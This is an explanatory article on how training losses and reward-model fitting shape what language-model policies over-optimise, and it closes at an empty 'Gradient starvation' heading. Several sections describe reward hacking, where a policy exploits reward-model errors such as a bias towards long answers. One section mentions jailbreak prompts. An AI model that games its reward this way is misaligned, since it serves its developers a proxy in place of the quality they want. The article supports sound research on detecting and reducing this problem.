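# How training loss functions shape the objectives models over-optimise

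## Losses, gradients, proxies and over-optimisation

A loss function compares a model's output with a target and returns a single number, larger for worse outputs. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues, 2023) catalogues 43 of the most widely used loss functions. Two losses applied to the same data can leave a model with different errors. This matters most when a developer uses the fitted model as a scorer and trains a second system to earn high scores from it, a standard step in making chatbots. The second system can raise its score by exploiting the scorer's errors as easily as by producing better outputs.

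### What a loss measures

Developers care about a model's error on future cases, and the average loss on the training examples is a substitute for it. Statisticians therefore define the expected loss as the average loss over every case that could arise, weighted by how likely each case is. The function with the lowest expected loss is called the minimiser, and *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels* (2025) describes it as an ideal solution on all future data. Nobody has all future data, so we can't compute the minimiser directly. Training lowers the average loss on a finite sample and, if the model is flexible enough, comes closer to the minimiser as the sample grows.

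Training lowers the loss by following the gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent computes these slopes, moves each parameter a small step downhill, and repeats. A parameter with a slope of zero doesn't move. What a model has learned when training stops therefore depends on where the loss is steep as well as where it is lowest.

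Two losses recur throughout the subject, and both apply to a forecaster who states a probability for an event. Cross-entropy, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Squared error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 0.9, the losses are as follows.

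| Outcome | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 |
| The event does not happen | −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 | (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 |

Cross-entropy loss grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty, whereas squared error can never exceed 1. If an event given a probability of 0.99 doesn't happen, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, and at 0.999 it is 6.9.

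Despite this difference, both losses are lowest in expectation when the forecast p equals the event's true probability η. *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a mathematical paper on classifiers, gives a short proof for squared error by rearranging its expected value, η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p², into η(1 − η) + (p − η)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals η. Expected cross-entropy similarly splits into a term that doesn't depend on the forecast and the KL divergence between the true probability and the forecast. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when they are the same.

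A loss function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. Ciampiconi and colleagues note that this is useful because any local minimum of a convex function is also the global one. A classifier usually produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a logit z into a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, and 2.2 becomes 0.9. For an event that did happen, the cross-entropy loss plotted against the logit falls from the upper left in an almost straight line, bends near zero and flattens towards the axis on the right. This curve is convex. The curve for squared error starts on the left as a plateau at height 1, drops in the middle and flattens again at 0. A line from the plateau to a point halfway down passes below the curve, so squared error is not convex in the logit, although it is convex in the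 probability. A convex loss does not make the training problem convex for a neural network, because the logit is a complicated function of millions or billions of parameters.

Developers often add a penalty term to the loss, multiplied by a coefficient that sets its weight. The most familiar penalties apply to the size of the parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter w, the data favour w = 1, and the total to minimise is (w − 1)² + λw². The minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ), so a coefficient of λ = 0.25 lowers w from 1 to 0.8. A larger coefficient shrinks w further and makes the model fit the data less closely.

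### Fitting a reward model, then optimising against it

The designer of a chatbot wants good answers, but no formula measures how good an answer is. OpenAI notes in a post on Goodhart's law that people must check a response carefully to judge qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, which is slow and expensive. The true objective is what the designer wants, and the proxy objective is the measurable stand-in that training rewards instead. For chatbots, the proxy is often a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outputs.

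*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual procedure as two stages that follow some preliminary training on example answers. In the fitting stage, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one. Developers usually turn these choices, called pairwise preferences, into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Annotators should therefore choose A about 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher than B, and about 88% of the time if it scores 2 points higher. The loss on each comparison is the cross-entropy between this probability and the annotator's choice. It depends only on the difference in scores, so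 adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and the data cannot determine how good an answer is in absolute terms.

Once the reward model is complete, developers use it to train the policy. The policy is the language model considered as a set of probabilities over possible answers to each prompt. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those with high scores. Training still minimises a loss, but the policy's loss is now, in essence, minus the reward. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy free to maximise the reward may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the version from which reinforcement learning started.

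Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise that needs no further training. It draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. KL divergence measures how much selection this involves. In an example from OpenAI's post, if one keeps drawing until an answer falls within some chosen tenth of the distribution, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Divergence grows so slowly with n that best-of-n suits only modest amounts of optimisation. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure, because a policy can move far from its starting point in ways that don't affect the reward.

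While a reward model is being fitted, the answers are fixed, and an error on a rare kind of answer adds almost nothing to the average loss. During optimisation the policy generates the answers and can make the rare kind common. A reward model that wrongly gives its highest scores to one answer in every thousand and scores the others perfectly would do very well on any ordinary test. Yet a batch of 1,000 draws contains at least one of the overrated answers about 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 will then choose one of them. Some methods merge the two stages by training the policy directly on preferences, so a single loss has to serve both purposes.

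### Goodhart's law and the length of answers

The general principle behind over-optimisation is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the idea to reward models and used the term overoptimization for optimising the proxy so far that it harms the true objective. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define the condition more precisely as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. Before over-optimisation begins, raising the proxy also raises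 the true objective, which is why people train on proxies.

A true reward that is lower than the proxy score does not by itself meet this definition. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, so the true reward is lower than the proxy score, but on average it still rises as the proxy score rises. The true reward can turn downward only if the error takes some other form.

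Answer length is an example that Gao and colleagues also use. Suppose that longer answers in the comparison data tend to be better because they explain more, and the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher. To use invented numbers, let the true quality of an answer of L hundred words be 6L − L², which peaks at 300 words. If the annotators saw only answers of 100 to 200 words, a reward model that scores answers at 2 + 3L would match the true quality at both ends of that range and come very close between them. At 300 words its score is 11 and the true quality is 9, and at 500 words its score is 17 and the true quality is 5. Over-optimisation begins at 300 words, which is longer than any answer the annotators judged, so checks on answers like theirs would not have revealed it. Length can also mislead within the range they saw. If informative answers merely happen to be long,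 padding a poor answer raises its score without improving it.

A single comparison cannot show which feature of an answer made the annotator prefer it. Liu and colleagues' survey gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on chatbot answers. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence advising the user to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second reply, which was both correct and several times longer. A reward model fitted to this pair could lower its loss by rewarding either correctness or length, and which one it rewards depends partly on the order in which gradient descent learns features.

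*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. The researchers trained policies based on the language model Llama-7B on three sets of preferences: human labels for long-form question answering (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and synthetic conversations (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens, or word pieces, to 230. When the researchers grouped answers by length, improvement within the groups made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, while the policy trained with the learned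 reward did so in 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour length too. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what the reward models rewarded than about the quality of the answers.

Length bias remains a problem, though its direction can reverse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of reward hacking, the broader term for raising a reward by means its designer did not intend, reports that the most common form exploits writing style, above all response length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. They paired wrong answers of about 180 words with right answers of similar length, and then with right answers padded to nearly 480 words. Length affected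 all five models' scores. An older model did no better than chance on the pairs of similar length but favoured the right answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the bias towards verbosity, had the opposite bias and could score a short wrong answer above a long right one. These results cover scores on one kind of question and do not establish how a policy trained on those scores would behave.

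### Minimum, gradients and penalties

A loss can shape what a policy later over-optimises through its minimum, through its gradients on the way there, and through its penalties.

The minimum of a loss determines what the model would predict with unlimited data, so collecting more data does not correct a distorted minimum. An appendix to *Learning new physics efficiently with nonparametric methods* (2022) derives the minimum for cross-entropy that weights errors on one class more heavily than errors on the other. The minimising logit is the true log-odds plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights. If a developer doubles the weight on cases where the event happens, a model that fits perfectly will forecast 67% for an event with a true probability of 50%. Unweighted cross-entropy avoids this distortion, but its minimum reproduces the labels, which may depart from the true objective.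 If annotators slightly prefer long answers, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward length.

Two losses with the same minimum can have very different gradients. When a model forecasts a probability p for an event that does not happen, the slope with respect to the logit is p for cross-entropy and 2p²(1 − p) for squared error. At a forecast of 0.99, these are 0.99 and about 0.02, so squared error barely corrects a confident mistake, because its curve is nearly flat there. Since training stops after a finite number of steps, the two losses can leave different errors even when trained on the same data. In the pairwise loss for reward models, the gradient from a pair shrinks as the better answer's score pulls ahead, and at a lead of 3 points it is below 5% of its maximum. If length alone has produced that lead, the pair provides very little further training signal about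 quality.

A penalty makes some ways of lowering the loss less effective and leaves the others unchanged. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent reward model, subtracting a penalty proportional to the answer's length in tokens. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test with open-ended factual questions, but did not change on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the shift came from the penalty and not from reinforcement learning itself. The result comes from one small policy and one reward model, with four random seeds per setting. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases of this kind, and none reported the evidence needed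 to tell whether a bias had been removed or replaced by another.

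## What each loss asks a model to predict

Two losses can be minimised by different predictions on the same data. Suppose three raters give answer A scores of 0, 0 and 10 and give answer B scores of 2, 2 and 2, and a reward model must assign one number to each answer. For B that number is 2 under any sensible loss. No single number fits all three ratings of A, and the best compromise depends on how the loss combines the errors.

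### Means, medians and quantiles

If the model predicts x for answer A, the total squared error is 2x² + (10 − x)². Each rating pulls x toward itself with a force proportional to its distance from x. The error is smallest where the pulls balance, at the mean of the ratings, 10/3 or about 3.33. Squared error therefore ranks A above B, by 3.33 to 2.

Absolute error is the distance between the prediction and the rating, without squaring. For a prediction x between 0 and 10, the total error for A is 2x + (10 − x), or 10 + x, so the best prediction for A is 0. Each rating now has the same influence however far it is from the prediction, so the best prediction is the median, the middle rating. Absolute error ranks B first, and two of the three raters also prefer B. But the median ranking doesn't always match the majority preference. If one rater scores A and B at 5 and 6, another at 0 and 1, and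 the last at 6 and 0, the median is 5 for A and 1 for B, yet two of the three prefer B.

Pinball loss is a weighted absolute error with a level τ between 0 and 1. Each unit by which the prediction is too low adds τ to the loss, and each unit by which it is too high adds 1 − τ. Its minimiser is the τ-quantile, the value below which a fraction τ of the ratings lie, so a level of 0.5 gives the median again. At a level of 0.8, raising the prediction for A by one unit adds 0.2 for each of the two low ratings and removes 0.8 for the high one, so the best prediction is 10. At any level below two thirds, raising the prediction adds more loss than it removes, so the best prediction is 0.

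Huber loss lies between squared and absolute error, growing with the square of the miss up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. For answer A, the best prediction is half the threshold until the threshold reaches 6.67, and the mean from there on. A therefore ranks first if the developer sets the threshold above 4, and B ranks first if it is below 4. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) shows that the family of losses for which this in-between summary is the best prediction includes, as limiting cases, the losses for the mean and for quantiles.

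| Loss | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.33 | 2 | A |
| Absolute error | 0 | 2 | B |
| Pinball loss, level 0.8 | 10 | 2 | A |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 0.5 | 2 | B |

Squared error is one of many losses minimised by the mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that, under mild conditions, these losses are exactly the Bregman functions. Any convex curve φ gives one, in which the loss for an outcome y is the gap at y between the curve and its tangent line at the prediction x. The curve t² gives squared error. The curve t ln t gives a loss whose total for answer A is 3x − 10 ln x plus a constant, which is again lowest at 10/3. The choice of curve changes how steeply the loss rises around the mean, in proportion to the curve's second derivative. For t ln t the second derivative is 1/x, so a miss of a given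 size adds more loss on an answer with a low average rating.

Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for single-number forecasts should either announce the loss in advance or name the summary statistic they want. The same advice applies to a developer who fits a reward model to ratings. Squared error trains the model to predict the average rating, so one enthusiastic rater can outweigh two unimpressed ones.

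### Probabilities and proper scoring rules

If an event is labelled 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the mean of the labels is the event's probability. Squared error and cross-entropy are both minimised by predicting the mean, so models trained with either learn probabilities. Absolute error is minimised by the median, which is whichever outcome is more common. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) warn about this in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of p has an expected absolute error of 0.6 − 0.2p. This is 0.48 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.40 for a forecast of 1, so the model learns to forecast the event with certainty.

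They also show that, among losses that raise the gap between forecast and outcome to some power, only the squared loss is lowest on average when the model forecasts the true probability. For an event that happens 90% of the time, the forecast with the lowest average loss is 75% with the power 3 and almost 99% with the power 1.5.

A loss that rewards honest probabilities is called a proper scoring rule. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed these rules during the 1970s to judge probability forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. Gneiting and Raftery give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). They treat the score as a reward, equal to minus the loss, so higher is better. Developers use the same convention when they train language models to state their confidence. A rule is proper if a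 forecaster who believes that an event has probability η maximises their expected score by reporting η, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

All proper scoring rules come from a single construction based on G(p), the average score of a forecaster who reports the true probability p. For the Brier score, G(p) is −p(1 − p), and for the log score it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Both curves are 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, where the outcome is certain, and reach their minimums at p = 0.5, which are −0.25 for the Brier score and about −0.69 for the log score.

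For a fixed report p, the forecaster receives one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so her average score is a straight line in the true probability η. This line meets the curve G at η = p, where the report is honest. If the rule is proper, the line never rises above G, because reporting p would then score better on average than reporting honestly. Every point on G therefore has a line that touches the curve there and never rises above it, which makes G convex. Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper rule. The tangent at p gives the scores for reporting p, with its height at η = 1 the score if the event happens and its height at η = 0 the score if it doesn't.

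S(p, event happens) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

S(p, event does not happen) = G(p) − pG′(p)

McCarthy gave a version of this result in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Savage made it part of his theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved it for forecasts of almost any kind.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | −(1 − p)² | ln p |
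| Score if it does not | −p² | ln(1 − p) |
| Expected honest score G(p) | −p(1 − p) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
| Second derivative of G | 2 | 1/(p(1 − p)) |

The expected extra loss from a wrong forecast is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent. If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecaster reports 0.9, the gap is 0.04 for the Brier score and 0.15 for the log score.

If the curve has a straight stretch, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Plain accuracy, for example, gives 1 for a forecast on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise. Its expected honest score is max(p, 1 − p), which is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance can expect the same score whether she reports 51%, 70% or 99%, so she gains nothing by misreporting her belief or by reporting it precisely.

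Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. One criterion from the 1990s scored a forecast of a number, given as a mean and a variance, by adding the variance to the squared error of the mean. It was meant to favour forecasts that were both accurate and precise. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a larger stated variance always increases the loss, so a forecaster does best by claiming a variance of zero, however uncertain she is.

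### How curvature weights errors

Buja and colleagues show that the slope of the expected loss at a forecast p is (p − η) times the second derivative of G at p. The first factor, the error, is the same for every proper scoring rule, so smooth rules differ only in the second factor, which is a weight. This weight is constant for the Brier score, but for the log score it is 4 at a forecast of 50%, 11 at 10% and 101 at 1%.

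A forecast of 2% for an event with a true probability of 1% is one percentage point too high, as is a forecast of 51% for an event with a true probability of 50%. Each error adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss. Under log loss, the error on the rare event adds about 16 times as much to the expected loss as the other error.

The weights can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast exceeds a cutoff c, and loses c if they act and the event doesn't happen, or 1 − c if they don't act and it does. Acting then has the lower expected loss exactly when the true probability exceeds c. Essentially every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of such users' losses over all cutoffs, with the weight at each cutoff given by the second derivative of G. The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally, while log loss gives a user with a cutoff of 1% about 25 times the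 weight of a user with a cutoff of 50%.

None of this changes the minimum if the model can represent the true probabilities, since every strictly proper rule is then minimised by the same forecasts, but it matters when the model can't. Suppose two equally common groups of cases have true probabilities of 1% and 50%, and the model can only produce forecasts that are exactly 40 percentage points apart. Trained with the Brier score, it splits the error equally and forecasts 5.5% and 45.5%. The same model trained on the same data with log loss forecasts about 1.5% and 41.5%, which is nearly right for the rare event but much further off for the other group than the Brier forecast.

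Buja and colleagues demonstrate the effect on an artificial data set that Hand and Vinciotti designed to show it. The data set has 4,000 points on a square, and the probability of the event climbs around one corner like a spiral staircase. The boundary between points above and below any given probability is a straight line, but its direction changes with the probability. In a simple logistic model, these boundaries are always parallel. When Buja and colleagues fitted the model with log loss, its 30% boundary ran roughly parallel to the true 50% boundary. When they used a proper scoring rule with its weight concentrated around 30%, the model's 30% boundary came close to the true one.

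They then tested real medical data, repeatedly splitting 724 cases from the Pima Indians Diabetes data set at random into training and test sets. A rule weighted towards high probabilities gave significantly lower decision costs than log loss at a cutoff of 95%. At 90% the gain was borderline, and at 50% the rule did slightly worse. The gain was therefore confined to the region the rule was weighted towards. They expected less benefit for flexible models, which have smaller errors to trade off.

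Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues for leaving the user's priorities out of the loss. Suppose a user considers a missed event four times as bad as a false alarm. The developer can train with ordinary cross-entropy and tell the user to act when the forecast probability reaches 20%. Or the developer can give four times the weight to errors on events that happen, which inflates the forecasts, and tell the user to act at 50%. With a perfect model, both methods lead to the same decisions.

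In practice, training adds penalties that pull forecasts towards the middle, and this pull doesn't scale with the class weights. Weighted training can then give the same forecast to cases that the model would otherwise have distinguished, and no later choice of cutoff can separate them. Gans proves that unweighted training is at least as good for any decision, provided that adding the preferences makes sharper predictions less valuable to the learner. He notes that this condition can fail when a weight exceeds 1. He also finds weighting can do better when users struggle to apply the right cutoff themselves.

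This theoretical result doesn't conflict with the diabetes experiment. Buja and colleagues changed the loss for a rigid model with a known cutoff, whereas Gans mainly considers a predictor whose future uses are uncertain. A reward model is closer to Gans's case, because the developer doesn't know which of its scores a policy will later depend on.

### Why cross-entropy leaves nothing out

For the log score, the slope of G is infinite at p = 0, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives a score of minus infinity. A single such event in the training data makes the average loss infinite, however good the other forecasts are.

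This applies directly to language models, which learn to predict the next token with cross-entropy. The softmax function that turns their logits into probabilities never produces exactly zero, so in practice the loss is large rather than infinite. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one in a million, the loss on that token is 13.8. A model trained this way has to keep some probability on everything that occurs in its training text, including text its developers don't want it to write.

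If a model is too simple for the data, training it with log loss makes it cover all the data, even if the fit is less accurate. Suppose half the observations are −3 and half are 3, and the model can only fit a bell curve. A narrow curve centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, fits half the data very well, but its average log loss is about 36 because it gives the other half almost no probability. The curve with the lowest loss, about 2.5, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so it peaks where there are no observations.

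The log score also doesn't depend on how a forecast divides the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. If the first of three possible outcomes happens, forecasts of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a log loss of 0.69, but their Brier losses, summed over the three outcomes, are 0.5 and 0.375. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 proof by Bernardo that, for probability density forecasts, the logarithm is essentially the only proper score with this property.

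### What comparisons reveal about the true score

Most reward models learn from choices between two answers, so their training data contain no numerical ratings. The usual cross-entropy loss on these choices, often called the logistic loss, is a proper scoring rule, which means it is lowest on average when the predicted probability of each choice equals the true probability.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, matching the probabilities means matching the differences between the answers' true scores, so the fitted scores equal the true scores plus a constant. This holds whichever pairs the raters compared, provided that the comparisons link all the answers together.

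The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can include the effects of some features. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, so fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A feature that always has the same value in both answers, such as the difficulty of the question, cancels out, so the comparisons contain no information about its weight.

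The Bradley–Terry assumption is strong because it requires all the answers to a prompt to fit on one scale, and the raters' choices to depend only on distances along it. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce those rates. The logistic loss is lowest when all three answers get the same score, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair even though the raters have a clear preference in each.

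### Raters who differ in ways the model cannot observe

Raters also disagree for reasons that are missing from the training data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such reasons hidden context. The rater's identity is one example, since developers normally pool everyone's choices. Another is the instruction the rater followed, if some raters judged helpfulness and others safety.

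Their main theorem concerns the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. For a reward model, the Borda count of an answer is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give every answer any score. Under these conditions, a model trained with the logistic loss scores answer A above answer B if and only if A has the higher Borda count. Adding a penalty on the size of the scores doesn't change the order.

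The proof uses the fact that every slope of the loss is zero at the minimum. Ignoring the penalty, the slope for a given answer is the number of wins the model predicts minus the number the answer actually had, so the two must be equal for every answer. Since predicted wins increase with the score, the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score.

One of their examples has three answers, a, b and c, and raters who value them as follows.

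| Share of raters | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value (expected utility) | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Answer a has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. The logistic loss nevertheless ranks b first, because b beats c 90% of the time and a beats c only 60%. If c has a score of 0, the fitted scores are about 1.17 for b and 1.03 for a. The model predicts that a beats b in 46% of comparisons, although the true figure is 60%. As with the two groups and the 40-point gap, one score per answer cannot represent the data exactly, and the choice of loss determines how the error is distributed.

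Fitting ratings by least squares gives a different result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every rater gives each answer a number, minimising squared error recovers the expected utility, which is the average value over all the hidden context. In the example it ranks a first, just as it ranked A first when the ratings were 0, 0 and 10. The Borda count instead ranks the answers by each rater's values and then averages the ranks. A rater who thinks one answer is slightly better than the rest therefore counts as much as one who thinks it is vastly better.

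They illustrate the harm with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The developer asks users which answers they prefer, and some answers mention the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students in the United States. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave it out. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose 1 point of value when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. The average gain is 1.2 points, so a model fitted to ratings would favour mentioning it. A model fitted to comparisons would favour leaving it out, because 80% of users prefer that, and the chatbot would stop telling low-income students about aid that could help them afford college.

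Expected utility isn't always the better choice. It gives the most influence to whoever has the strongest feelings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It also depends on ratings meaning the same thing to everyone, and one person's 10 may be another's 6. The two methods agree if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, but diverge when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as with the Pell Grant.

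Because the loss implements a voting rule, raters may gain by voting strategically. Social choice theorists have long known that the Borda count has this weakness. Suppose three raters prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while two prefer Y to Z and Z to X. Answer X wins 60% of its comparisons and Y wins 70%, so Y comes first. If the three raters who favour X pretend to like Y least, ranking Z above it, Y's win rate falls to 40%, Z's rises to 50%, and X comes first with the same 60%.

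Fitting to ratings has a similar problem. The rater who gave A a score of 10 alone put it ahead of B. With an honest score of 5, A's average would have been 1.67, below B's 2. The paper has no experiment that tests whether annotators behave this way, and a paid annotator who judges a few random pairs has little chance to. Users who rate a product they rely on, and who can coordinate, have more opportunity to do so.

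### Separating the loss from the data

Tang and colleagues, who study these losses mainly as ways to train a policy directly, show that squared error on comparisons gives much the same Borda ranking as the logistic loss. Each comparison is coded as 1 if the first answer won and −1 if it lost, and the difference in scores is fitted to that number. Whatever the raters' preferences are, the best score for an answer is then twice its average win rate against the answers in the data, plus a constant. In the example with a, b and c, the scores are 0.47, 0.53 and 0, in the same order as those from the logistic loss.

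The ranking by win rate therefore comes from the comparisons and from giving each answer a single score. Squared error recovers expected utility when the labels are ratings and win rates when the labels are choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of expected utilities from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone values answer a at 0, and raters are evenly split over answer b. If half of them value b at 3 and half at −1, its average is 1 and it should rank above a. If the values are instead 1 and −3, its average is −1 and it should rank below a. Exactly half the raters choose b in both cases, so the comparisons are identical and changing the loss can't produce the right ranking in both.

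Both losses rank answers by their average win rate against the answers in the data, so the ranking also depends on how common each answer is. In the example with a, b and c, all three were equally common. If c makes up less than a quarter of the answers, a's win rate overtakes b's and the reward model ranks a first, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

The losses still differ in how far apart they place the scores. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is correct and nearly all the answers in the data have a true score of 0. An answer with a true score of 3 beats them 95% of the time, and one with a true score of 6 beats them 99.8% of the time. With enough data, the logistic loss recovers the scores of 3 and 6. Squared error gives the two answers almost the same score, because their win rates are almost the same. Both losses rank the answers in the same order, but under squared error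 a model gains almost no reward for improving from the first answer to the second.

### Learning a spread as well as a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible scores. In the simpler version, the model predicts the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the loss for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the winner's curve exceeds one from the loser's. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a wide curve. Their proof about comparisons still applies, so the method can reveal that raters disagree but can't guarantee the correct average.

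They tested it on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They also collected pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful information, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

| Training data and method | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
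|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard loss | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard loss | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard loss | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution over fixed score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, same model, ranked by its 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself. When answers were scored by the mean, the model preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from ranking answers by a very low quantile of the distribution, so that an answer scores well only if it would satisfy nearly every kind of rater. This cut the rate of preferring harmful replies to roughly half the standard model's, but lowered accuracy by two points. The bell-curve version's rate fell less, to 20.3%.

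The distributions also reflected the mixture of instructions. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the bell-curve model trained on helpfulness, 0.77 for the one trained on harmlessness, and 0.53 for the one trained on both. The researchers measured which reply the reward models preferred but did not train a chatbot against them, so a policy might still find other answers that the low quantile overrates.

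## Which features the gradient teaches first

The results about means, medians and win rates describe a model at the minimum of its loss. Real models approach that minimum by following the gradient, and they learn some features long before others. A feature learned early can fit most of the examples by itself. How well the model then learns the other features depends on how much gradient the loss still gives for examples the model already gets right.

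### The slope for a single example

Suppose a model uses the logistic function to turn a logit z into a probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to z is the product of the two, so p(1 − p) cancels and leaves p − y.

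Slope of cross-entropy: p − y

For squared error, the slope with respect to p is 2(p − y). This does not cancel the slope of the logistic function, so the gradient is still small where that function is flat.

Slope of squared error on the probability: 2(p − y)p(1 − p)

A developer can also drop the logistic function and fit the raw score z directly to the label.

Slope of squared error on the raw score: 2(z − y)

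Gradient descent moves the score against the slope of the loss, so the push on the score is minus that slope. The pushes below are for an event that happens, and a positive number raises the score.

| Score z | Cross-entropy | Squared error on the probability | Squared error on the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 0.993 | 0.013 | 12 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 (mildly right) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0 |
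| 5 (right by a wide margin) | 0.007 | 0.0001 | −8 |

On a confident mistake, cross-entropy pushes about 75 times as hard as squared error on the probability, whether the model or the label is wrong. At a score of 5, cross-entropy still pushes the score up slightly, and this push never quite reaches zero. Squared error on the raw score pushes it back down toward the target of 1, with a loss of 16, compared with 1 for an undecided example. Because of this penalty, easy examples continue to affect training, though it seems odd to penalise a correct answer.

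The push on the score then changes the parameters. If the score is a weighted sum of features, each feature's weight changes by the push on each example times the feature's value in that example, summed over the examples. The weight is therefore changed only by examples that contain the feature and still have a push.

### Gradient starvation

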